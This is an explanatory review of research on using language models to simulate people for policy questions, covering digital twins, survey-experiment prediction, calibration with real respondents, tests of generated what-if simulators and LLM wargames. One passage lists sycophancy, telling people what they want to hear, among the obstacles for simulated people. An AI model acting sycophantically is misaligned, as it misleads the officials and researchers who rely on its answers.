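This result means little without knowing how well a cruder method would do. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and put the same questions to their twins. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, where a twin that is one point off on a seven-point scale, for example, scores 0.833.

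The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with just 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party. Adding the person's hundreds of other answers raised the score by only 0.002.

They did help the model tell people apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for simulations that had only the demographic facts. (A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two similar people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might give 3 for both, and the twins might give 3 and 5. Every simulated answer is one point off, but only the twins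 put the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.20 is still low, about the same as the one between height and intelligence. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

The strongest results of 2026 are more encouraging. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulates 1,052 US adults, and its 2026 revision uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

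The table compares simulations given only demographic facts with simulations given the interview and survey answers. The researchers always removed the answer the model had to predict.

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers predicted correctly | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (their own consistency) |
| Correlation with personality scores | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 (their own consistency) |
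| Average error in money games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (their own consistency) |
| Spread of survey answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Median size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The demographic simulations were hardly more accurate than always picking the sample's most common survey answer, which would have been right 59.3% of the time. Using interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency in their own answers.

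Detailed information helped much more here than in the study by Peng and colleagues, where it helped little. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the questions here were also closer to the information supplied. The model could read a person's other answers to the same survey, and the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, as a government with a new policy would want to do.

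The simulations do have one advantage over older methods. A conventional statistical model predicted 72.6% of the survey answers, almost as many as the simulations, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question. The language model didn't need those answers, which don't exist for a new question.

In the money games, the extra information did not help. The simulations were no better than predicting the sample's average choice for everyone, which gave an error of 0.28. They tended to choose closer to whatever would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. There were only five games, but they are a more relevant test than an attitude survey for a question such as who would take up a subsidy.

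Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and two others have a stake in Simile or a company like it. The researchers collected the data before either company existed, and they report the failures in the games prominently.

### Averages and groups

A simulation's errors about individuals mostly don't cancel out, so its averages are often wrong too. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes.

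One way to judge this error is to calculate how many real people we would need to ask to get a similarly accurate average. The average answer of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. An error of g standard deviations is therefore about as large as the error from asking 1/g² people. An error of 0.35 is equivalent to asking about eight people, which Peng and colleagues round to ten. Park and colleagues found average errors of 0.31 with demographic facts and 0.16 with interviews and surveys, equivalent to asking about 10 and 39 people.

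This is only a rough guide, because the error varies from question to question. But the error is systematic, so simulating more people doesn't remove it, and a simulated poll of 100,000 can still be only about as accurate as ten real interviews.

The direction of the errors matters too. Peng and colleagues' twins were more trusting than the people they represented, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. A health ministry that used them to test a new levy would probably overestimate public support for it.

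Accuracy also differs between groups. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

Some of these gaps shrink when simulations use richer information. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups. Interviews and surveys reduced the gap to 5.2 points. The participants' own consistency also varied by 5.2 points, so some of the apparent bias may come from groups whose members change their answers more often. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. An official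 whose policy mainly affects one group needs evidence about that group, because a simulation with a good overall score could still make a large error for that group.

### The average persona

Simulated people also resemble each other too much. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "average persona" problem and traces it to training, which rewards a language model for predicting likely text and so favours common views over rare ones.

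For example, in one game each player picks a number and tries to get as close as possible to two thirds of the average pick. People's picks cluster at 33, 50 and 66. GPT-4's did too, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people did. Someone who checked only the most popular picks would have thought the simulation was excellent.

In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread was 70% of the human spread with demographic facts and 87% with interviews and surveys. Even a 13% shortfall in spread causes a much larger shortfall in the number of people with extreme views. If the ministry is worried about protests, it most needs to know about the people most hostile to its policy. Suppose that opinions of the policy follow a bell curve and that the simulation gets the average exactly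 right. Out of 10,000 real people, about 230 would be more than two standard deviations below the average. Out of 10,000 simulated people, only about 110 would be that hostile at 87% of the human spread, and only about 20 at 70%.

Simulated people's opinions also follow political ideology too closely. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the correlation between an attitude and political ideology averaged 0.26. It was 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the ones that used interviews and surveys. Simulated people are less likely than real people to hold views that are unusual for their political camp, so a simulated society can have too little disagreement within each camp and too much between camps. This fits Smith's finding that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between groups.

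Researchers often don't check whether simulated people vary as much as real people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found that it was too small.

### The effect of a change

Simulated people have done best at predicting the results of survey experiments, in which researchers show different versions of a text to different people and compare their answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported that effects simulated with GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

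The final version of *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans who had seen each version of an experiment, then compared the average answers between versions to predict the effects. These predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation between predicted and actual effects remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff. The model can't have read those results, so this is some of the best evidence that simulated people can predict something new.

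But the simulations consistently overestimated the size of the effects, and a correlation doesn't show this. Suppose three leaflets raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulator predicts 5, 10 and 15. The correlation is 1. The ministry would pick the right leaflet, but it would expect a gain of 15 points and get 3.

Park and colleagues found the same pattern across their five experiments. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92 for simulations with interviews and surveys, but the median simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. A real trial planned around an effect that much too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the people it needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

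In one of the five experiments, real people showed practically no effect. The demographic simulations produced a statistically significant effect, and the simulations with only survey answers produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The simulations with interviews correctly produced no significant effect.

Results are weaker outside ordinary survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that the 2024 predictions had low correlations with the results of field experiments, where people act in their normal surroundings. The predictions were also inaccurate about how an effect differs between demographic groups.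 According to *The AI interviewer*, when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, they reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Officials need to predict interactions when they want to know, for example, whether a subsidy works better for women than for men.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report a better result for field experiments. Their system predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments from leading economics research with 78% accuracy. It had particular trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Since the experiments came from well-known published work, the model's training data may have included information about some of them.

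Peng and colleagues found what looks like an example of this. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. A ministry that validated its simulated citizens only on famous experiments would have concluded that they respond to defaults as people do.

Realistic-looking data also don't establish whether simulated people answer and act like real people (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026).

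### Convincing people, wrong society

So far the simulated people have mostly answered alone. In many simulators they also talk to and influence each other, and researchers have often checked only whether this behaviour is believable.

The habit of judging simulated people by their believability goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 language-model characters in a small virtual town. A hundred people judged how believable the characters' interview answers were, compared with answers from simpler versions and answers written by a human. Believability was a sensible measure there because the researchers were aiming for it, but it is a much worse test for a simulation that will inform policy.

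*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which simulated people interact. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective assessments, and 15 used nothing else. In some studies, people or a language model judged whether the behaviour was plausible. In others, the researchers argued that the results resembled familiar social patterns. The search ended in March 2025 and one person classified all the studies, so the numbers may be out of date or slightly off.

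These tests are now very easy to pass. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 and had to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. A test that the model passes more often than people do can't distinguish a good simulation of people from a bad one.

Even if each simulated person is convincing, their interactions could produce the wrong outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied cases where people act once enough others have acted. In a bank with 100 depositors, for example, one might withdraw her money whatever happens, another after seeing one person withdraw, a third after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first withdrawal would then trigger the second, which would trigger the third, until all 100 have withdrawn.

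If average personas replace these depositors, half withdraw after seeing 49 others do so, and the other half after seeing 50. The average threshold is still 49.5, but nobody goes first, so nobody withdraws and the simulated bank is safe. Each simulated depositor could give an articulate and reasonable explanation for waiting, and a judge who read all 100 explanations would find nothing wrong.

Interaction can also magnify small errors. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of the discussion site Reddit in which early likes and dislikes influenced later reactions, as they do among real users. The simulated users followed the crowd more than real ones did. Each reaction may look normal, but excess conformity compounds because each user who follows the crowd adds to the crowd that the next user sees.

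A simulation does not always need believable individuals. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model, very simple agents with mild preferences about their neighbours produce segregated neighbourhoods. Wu and colleagues cite a language-model version in which segregation emerges even though the simulated people are rather alike. Whether a lack of diversity matters depends on the outcome being simulated, and it probably matters a great deal for bank runs, protests and market crashes.

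Larooij and Törnberg recommend testing the behavior most relevant to a simulation's purpose by comparing repeated runs with human data. To study how a social network's algorithm affects its users, for example, a researcher should check whether simulated users share posts and form connections as real users do, while the writing style of the simulated posts is almost irrelevant.

### Using real answers to correct simulated ones

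Most of the studies above compare simulated people with real ones in some cases to help researchers decide whether to trust the simulations in others. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, calls this heuristic validation. Her *Validating language models as study participants*, which describes a paper she wrote with Broska, Sun and Shaw, argues that it can't support firm conclusions about human behaviour. Even errors that are very small on average can distort the answer if they are related to what is being studied. For example, if a simulation predicts rich people's opinions more accurately than poor people's, its estimate of how income affects opinion may be wrong.

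Her alternative is statistical calibration. Researchers ask some real people the same question, measure how far the simulated answers are off, and correct for it. One method uses a prediction-powered estimator, which for an average can take this form:

estimate = Y + λ × (S_large − S_matched)

Here Y is the average answer of the real respondents, and S_matched is the average simulated answer for those same people. S_large is the average simulated answer for a much larger group of people from the same population who weren't surveyed. The weight λ controls how much the simulated answers count.

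Suppose 52% of 500 real people support a wage subsidy, but 70% of their simulated counterparts do. Among 50,000 other simulated people, support is 72%. With a weight of 0.5 on the difference between the two simulated averages, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (72 − 70) = 53%. The simulation overstates support in both averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error. The remaining difference suggests that the 500 people happened to be slightly less supportive than the population. Pooling the 50,000 simulated answers with the 500 real ones would have given almost 72%.

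How much the simulated answers help depends on r, the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. With a very large simulated group, the best weight is r × σ_Y/σ_S, where σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers. The variance of the estimate is then:

variance = σ_Y² × (1 − r²)/n

Here n is the number of real respondents. Without the simulated answers, the variance would be σ_Y²/n, so the effect is the same as having more real people:

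effective sample size = n/(1 − r²)

Peng and colleagues' twins achieved a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, a study with 500 real respondents has an effective sample size of 500/0.96, or 521, so adding tens of thousands of simulated people is equivalent to adding 21 real ones. At a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size would be 500/0.36, or 1,389, which would be a very useful gain.

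Results so far are nearer the low end. According to Hullman, the few existing demonstrations with human subjects increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 by this formula. She adds that in fields such as psychology, people's behaviour is so noisy that no model could predict it very well.

Park and colleagues' simulations had a correlation of 0.86 with people's personality scores, which would make 500 people as informative as about 1,900. But the method also needs simulations of many people who didn't answer the question, and each one requires a two-hour interview. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Asking people a single question directly would be much cheaper, so the interviews make financial sense only if researchers reuse them for many questions.

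Calibration has other limits. If the real respondents don't represent the population of interest, the correction will be wrong. Experiments need real participants in every condition. Calibration is impossible when no real person can take part, as in a study of a future war. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several calibration estimators improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between human data and simulated answers.

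### Should anyone use simulated people yet?

Anthis and colleagues think simulated people are realistic enough for pilot and exploratory studies. They name five obstacles to wider use: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), "alienness", and poor generalization to new situations. They think all five can be addressed, and expect better models, richer information about people and training on social science data to help. Park and colleagues' results support the expectation about richer information, which reduced seven of the eight distortions they measured. The exception was the tendency to play money games too rationally.

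Simulated people can mislead researchers even in exploratory work. Hullman points out that many behavioural studies look for small effects, so a slight bias in a simulated pilot could lead researchers to pursue the wrong effect or drop a good idea. In an earlier post, she doubts that simulated people can reveal new facts about human behaviour, because researchers would need human data on the same question to know whether the simulation was accurate. She is more positive about using them to explore what might happen under particular assumptions and to plan studies.

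The lack of diversity is a problem too when officials use an app like Singapore's Echo to look for objections to a draft. They presumably want the unusual objections, since they can think of the obvious ones themselves, but the unusual ones are what an average persona is most likely to leave out. The objections the app does find can still be useful, but finding none is weak evidence that a draft is uncontroversial.

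Wu and colleagues think that when simulated people vary too little, a study can support claims about general patterns in a group, but not about exact proportions or what particular individuals would do. For example, a researcher could say that rumours spread faster in one kind of network than in another, but not that 37% of users would believe them. Most of the studies Wu and colleagues reviewed already kept to claims about general patterns. Taillandier and colleagues take a similar view. They see value in games and training exercises, accept exploratory work if the results hold up across prompts and models, and consider precise forecasts of elections or policy effects unsupported by current methods.

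*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) argues that researchers should stop expanding and first agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests, because otherwise people will use unvalidated simulators for high-stakes decisions. This would delay some useful work, but the dispute over digital twins shows why common tests are worth having. The same kind of system looked excellent at 88% of human consistency and unimpressive when Peng and colleagues compared it with 14 demographic facts.

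Pew Research Center, which runs some of the best-known US opinion polls, does not use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*). It accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that part of the point of polling is to ask real people. Better simulations wouldn't answer this objection. When a government consults its citizens, it gives them a say as well as learning what they think, and a simulated citizen can't have that say for them.

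## Can a simulator that fits the past answer what-if questions?

A ministry planning a subsidy and a loan office planning its staffing both want to know what would happen if they changed something, but their records only show what happened without the change. Many rules can produce the same records and still lead to completely different outcomes once the change is made.

The loan program that ignored how long applicants took over a form, from the study by Abdul-Muumin and colleagues, is a simple example. The records fit two rules equally well, and the program used the second:

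finish = start + recorded time

finish = start + 1 day

Every past applicant took exactly a day, and the rules disagree only about an applicant who takes some other time, so a million more such records would not help to choose between them. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. When an applicant does take some other time, the second rule's error spreads to other applicants waiting for the same staff.

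### Testing the change as well as the past

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built Vouch, a software library that releases or withholds a generated program's answer to each what-if question. For example, a manager might ask when a job would finish if one technician were away from 8:00 to 12:00 on the first day.

A language model first turns the question into a structured change that specifies the set of records, the worker, the hours and the outcome to report. Vouch then checks this change against the process document and rejects it if, for example, it names a technician who isn't in the document.

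Vouch then runs the program on the unchanged records and requires it to reproduce every recorded outcome exactly. The loan program passed this test, called the history check.

Next, Vouch tests how the program handles this kind of change. Software testers usually compare a program's output with a known right answer, but here the right answer is what the manager is trying to find out. Vouch instead uses metamorphic tests, which run a program on two related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, on a map with no one-way streets, the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a route planner gives 12 km one way and 15 km the other, a tester can tell it has a fault without knowing the true distance.

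For the absent technician, the simulator passes if the technician starts no task between 8:00 and 12:00. To test a change in how long something takes, Vouch adds time, such as an hour, to the same step for a different applicant. That applicant's results must change, and nothing earlier may change. The loan program fails this test because its output stays the same.

Another test changes how often cases take each route through the process. The records include the random number that decided each case's route. If a case takes route A whenever its number is below A's probability, a case with the number 0.5 takes route A when the probability is 0.6 but must switch to route B when it falls to 0.3. Six loan programs passed the history check but ignored such changes. For one change, all six gave the recorded finishing time, which was 44 hours too early. Vouch detected the fault because another case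 should have switched routes and didn't.

Vouch also logs each program's failures. If a program has mishandled a particular technician's absence, Vouch does not answer later questions about that technician's absence. A pass applies only to the set of records used in the test, so a program must be tested again when there are new records.

Vouch releases an answer only if the program has passed the history check, has no relevant failure on record, and has passed at least one test that exercises the changed input without failing any such test. Otherwise it withholds the answer and gives the reason.

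The researchers tested Vouch on 62 programs written by two of Anthropic's Claude models, for a total of 7,056 program-question pairs. The correct answers came from simulators the researchers had built and checked separately.

| Check | Share of questions answered | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the platform's own | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check and tests not aimed at the change | 84.9% | 205 |
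| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Tests chosen without regard to the question caught almost nothing that the history check had missed. When Claude Haiku 5.5 judged a sample of the answers, 1.1% of those it accepted were wrong, compared with 0.2% for Vouch at the same coverage. A stronger Claude model did as well as Vouch, but on a much smaller sample.

Vouch's gain came almost entirely from one of the three platforms that generated the programs. On the other two, the history check alone did just as well. Vouch also withheld 430 of the 6,075 correct answers. That loss is reasonable if a wrong answer would have serious consequences, but hard to justify if the programs rarely make this kind of error.

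Vouch did much worse when the rules of the process changed. The researchers added one worker to a pool, noted the change in the document, and supplied records made under the new rules. Every program failed to reproduce those records, so Vouch answered none of the questions. This was safer than releasing every answer, since 47% of the programs' answers were wrong. But a simpler check, which accepted an answer only if a language model reached the same one by reading the document, released answers to 47% of the questions, all of them correct.

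The benchmark was also easier than modeling a real business. It supplied every random value behind the workflow records, and no real office would know those values. Both the tests and the right answers came from the written rules. If staff at a real loan office routinely skip a step in those rules, a program could pass every test and still be wrong about the office. In simulation terms, Vouch does verification, and the office would still need to validate the program against what its staff do.

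### When people react to the policy

Nobody has written down the rules of a society, and people may change their behaviour when the government changes its policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that, because of such changes, the statistical models governments used to choose economic policies could make good short-term forecasts and still provide no useful information about the effects of a different policy. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

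His argument is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose unemployment is low when inflation is higher than people expected, because firms are paying wages that they agreed before prices rose:

u = 5 − 0.5 × (i − e)

Here u is the unemployment rate, i is inflation and e is the inflation that people expected, all in per cent. Suppose also that people have always expected 2%. Then a simpler equation fits the records just as well:

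u = 6 − 0.5 × i

The government now considers keeping inflation at 4% permanently. The simpler equation predicts that unemployment will fall from 5% to 4%. But people soon come to expect 4% inflation, so unemployment returns to 5%, as the true equation predicts. Expected inflation never varied in the records, just as the time on the loan form never did.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured a related failure in neural networks trained to imitate an economy. A standard type of economic model, in which people plan ahead, stood in for the real economy. The networks' errors were below 0.1 in ordinary conditions, but after very large shocks they reached 3 to 4 for the most flexible networks. When a policy change moved the economy into unfamiliar conditions, training the networks on data from other policies reduced their errors by a factor of 10 to 280. But this extra data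 came from the same economic model that supplied the right answers, whereas a finance ministry could only generate such data from a model that may be wrong.

Simulated citizens can read about a new tax and change their plans, which a fixed equation can't do, but this answers the Lucas critique only if they react as real people would. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a simulated economy in which the citizens also vote periodically on who sets the taxes, and claims that this mitigates the critique by letting the rules evolve. But a simulated vote provides no evidence that the citizens' reactions to a tax match those of real people.

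The critique matters less for small policy changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites earlier economists' argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change, so predictions based on past behaviour can remain useful for a while. This is more helpful to a central bank that moves interest rates slightly more than usual than to a ministry announcing a $2 billion wage subsidy, because the ministry wants employers to notice the change.

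### What would make a simulated society evidence?

Fitting a simulator more closely to people's answers can make its predictions of a policy's effects worse. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* tested this with an experiment on climate messages that had 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The researchers chose prompts using only people who had seen no message, much as a ministry would have to before running a trial. The prompt that fitted these people best, which included the answers of similar respondents, increased the error in the predicted effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale. The three models were small and are now old, but a user of a newer model would still need effects from a real experiment to check for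 the same problem.

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale for how plausible a simulator is as an explanation, and illustrate it with a simulated social network:

- **Level 0:** The modellers let simulated users post and watch what happens.
- **Level 1:** They define a pattern, such as polarisation, and reproduce it.
- **Level 2:** They propose a cause, for example that users engage with posts they agree with and the feed promotes popular posts. They also state which parts of the simulator represent which parts of the real platform.
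- **Level 3:** They add evidence, such as starting opinions from a survey and a ranking rule that a real platform has documented.

Suppose the platform wants to know whether a different feed would reduce polarisation. A level 1 simulator will produce an answer, but the polarisation in the simulation might come from the prompts or from who is connected to whom. If so, the platform can learn little about the real feed from that answer. At level 2, the modellers have at least committed to an explanation that an experiment could prove wrong.

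The scale is more useful for finding missing evidence than for deciding when there is enough. Any relevant evidence can get a simulator to level 3, and Zhao and colleagues leave each field to judge the quality of that evidence.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a university's emergency-planning team that worked with simulations for a year. The team doubted the predictions but found the simulations useful for brainstorming. Mistakes in the simulations reminded the planners of practical concerns, such as wheelchair ramps in an evacuation. They began to trust the simulations more after one matched what they knew of a real graduation ceremony. That match is some evidence that a simulation of the next ceremony would be accurate, but much weaker evidence that a simulation of an evacuation would be, because people move for different reasons in an evacuation.

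The 2026 position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* proposes a stricter standard. It argues that a simulated result could come from the model's training, from the simulated people doing what their prompts imply, or from interactions among those people. All three can produce the same outcome, so an accurate prediction doesn't show which was responsible. Under this standard, simulations may generate hypotheses or forecasts, but they count as evidence only when their identifying assumptions, which let a researcher rule out the other explanations, are "explicit, testable, and stress-tested".

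Suppose a central bank simulates a bank run and concludes that rumours caused it. This conclusion assumes that the simulated depositors panic because of what they hear from each other. Researchers can test this by running the simulation again with no contact between depositors. If the depositors still panic, rumours weren't needed to cause the run.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) developed a more thorough version of this test in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. They add a one-sentence rule to every simulated person's description, such as that the person dislikes being in the minority, and compare the outcome with that of an otherwise identical run. They repeat this with different models and wordings, then read the logs to check whether events happened in the order the explanation requires. Of 23 such rules, 12 clearly had the predicted effect.

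The logs were sometimes inconsistent with the explanation. One simulation was supposed to show generosity spreading from person to person, but some effects appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen what their partners did. In another, different wordings of a dislike of inequality moved the outcome in opposite directions. Tests like these can rule out a bad explanation of what happened in the simulator, but Liu and colleagues say researchers still need data on real people to learn whether the remaining explanations hold outside it.

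### Do good forecasts count as evidence?

Requiring a known mechanism may be too strict. If a forecaster has correctly predicted the results of fifty new experiments, its next prediction deserves some weight, even if nobody knows how the forecaster does it. Language models have predicted the results of survey experiments well, including unpublished ones.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. Vivalt gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only papers whose results came out after a model's training cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. If monthly earnings had a standard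 deviation of $1,000, that would be within $53. The model's average squared error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect, and 39% lower than the error from predicting the average effect in the other papers.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83% of them. For policies that resemble these experiments, it now looks too sweeping to call precise estimates of policy effects "methodologically unsupported", as Taillandier and colleagues do.

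However, Vivalt's models forecast the effects directly, without simulating anyone. In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that a model was much better at stating the direction of an effect than at producing it with simulated participants. A ministry therefore can't treat the track record of direct forecasts as evidence that a simulated society is reliable, even if both use the same language model. If it only needs the size of an effect, a direct forecast may serve it better than a simulation.

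A good score can also come from knowing the setting and not the intervention. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested this by hiding the drug. Koyun had models predict the difference between the treated group and the comparison group in drug trials, with and without information identifying the treatment. The measure of what a model gains from that information is:

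skill = 1 − (error with the drug shown ÷ error with the drug hidden)

Both errors are average squared errors. A model trained on past trials beat a simple baseline by 21% when it was given the drug and by 30% when the drug was hidden, so its apparent success did not come from information about the treatment. Claude Sonnet 5 beat the baseline by 57% with the drug shown and 46% with it hidden, a skill of 0.20. This score probably understates how much the model has learned about treatments, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the type of drug.

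Koyun also swapped the treated group and the comparison group, which amounts to a metamorphic test. After the swap, a correct prediction should change sign. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions did so in 86% of cases, compared with 7% for the model trained on past trials. A ministry could run both tests on its simulated citizens at little cost, by hiding the subsidy from them and by swapping the descriptions of the old and new policies.

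Results for a single intervention can be much worse than the average over many. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. They trained several older language models on a pilot sample of a fifth of each trial and tested them on people the models hadn't seen. The models reproduced the vaccination rates well but mostly failed to learn the interventions' effects. In Sweden, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the unseen people but only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across all five Swedish interventions, predicting no effect was at least as accurate as using the models trained on the pilot alone. The estimates of the real effects were too uncertain to show whether the models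 had learned anything, so even a fairly large trial may be too small to validate a simulator.

Simulated people also tend to react to interventions that don't work on real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that when Cui and colleagues used language models to replicate published experiments, the models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A ministry could easily find that its leaflet works in simulation when it has no effect on real people.

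A method's record of accurate forecasts is therefore evidence for its forecast about a new intervention if that intervention is similar to the ones in the record. Vivalt's record would be some evidence for a forecast about a trial that gives a wage subsidy to a few hundred firms. It would be weaker evidence for a forecast about a national subsidy, because a trial leaves most of the economy unchanged. When every firm gets the subsidy, competitors may raise wages too, and firms may delay hiring until it begins. Using the forecast for the national policy assumes that such reactions are small. The ministry can state that assumption and partly test it by giving the subsidy to many firms in some towns and few in others, then comparing the results.

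## Can wargames played by language models guide strategy?

A government can't test a war the way it can test a subsidy in a few towns, so armed forces hold wargames. In a typical game, teams of people play the sides of an invented conflict. They take turns deciding what their side does, and an adjudicator rules on what happens.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, divide wargames into those that teach and those that try to answer a question. They would rather use the second kind to learn which intelligence a player ignores, or whether working in a team makes people more aggressive, than to find out who would win, which is seldom the question. Players can explain their reasons in the debrief. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that good designers treat a game as a very expensive one-off research project whose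 outcome may matter less than how it is played.

One game can still influence policy. Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its players. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game was one reason US policymakers stopped counting on keeping a nuclear war limited.

A language model can do several jobs in a wargame, and its mistakes are easier to catch in some than in others. Panda and Reddie think language models are suited to writing the scenario, including surprises for the players, and to searching hundreds of pages of notes for patterns afterwards. A person can catch mistakes in both jobs by reading the scenario before the game and checking the patterns against the notes.

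When a language model plays a side or adjudicates in a wargame, it invents events that nobody can check against a record. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a practitioner is happy for AI to play the adversary and draft rulings, but wants a person to make the final ruling and separate real insights from quirks of the game.

### What could validation mean for a war nobody has fought?

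Wargamers would ideally validate a simulated war over Taiwan by comparing it with a real one. No such war has happened, so they have to compare it with something else.

Researchers can give people and language models the same scenario and compare their moves. This tests whether the models play like people, but not whether people in a game act like governments in a crisis, when real cities are at risk.

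Past crises at least involved real governments, and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has connected its wargaming platform to a database of 496 of them. But language models are trained on accounts of famous crises, which can affect how they play. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A tester who only checked that France invaded would have passed the simulator. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, propose starting from the historical record and changing more and more of it, to find out when the model stops reproducing what happened.

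Experts can also judge whether the moves are plausible. They know more about how a country has behaved in the past than most people who judge believability, but they may disagree with each other, and they may all be wrong about the next crisis.

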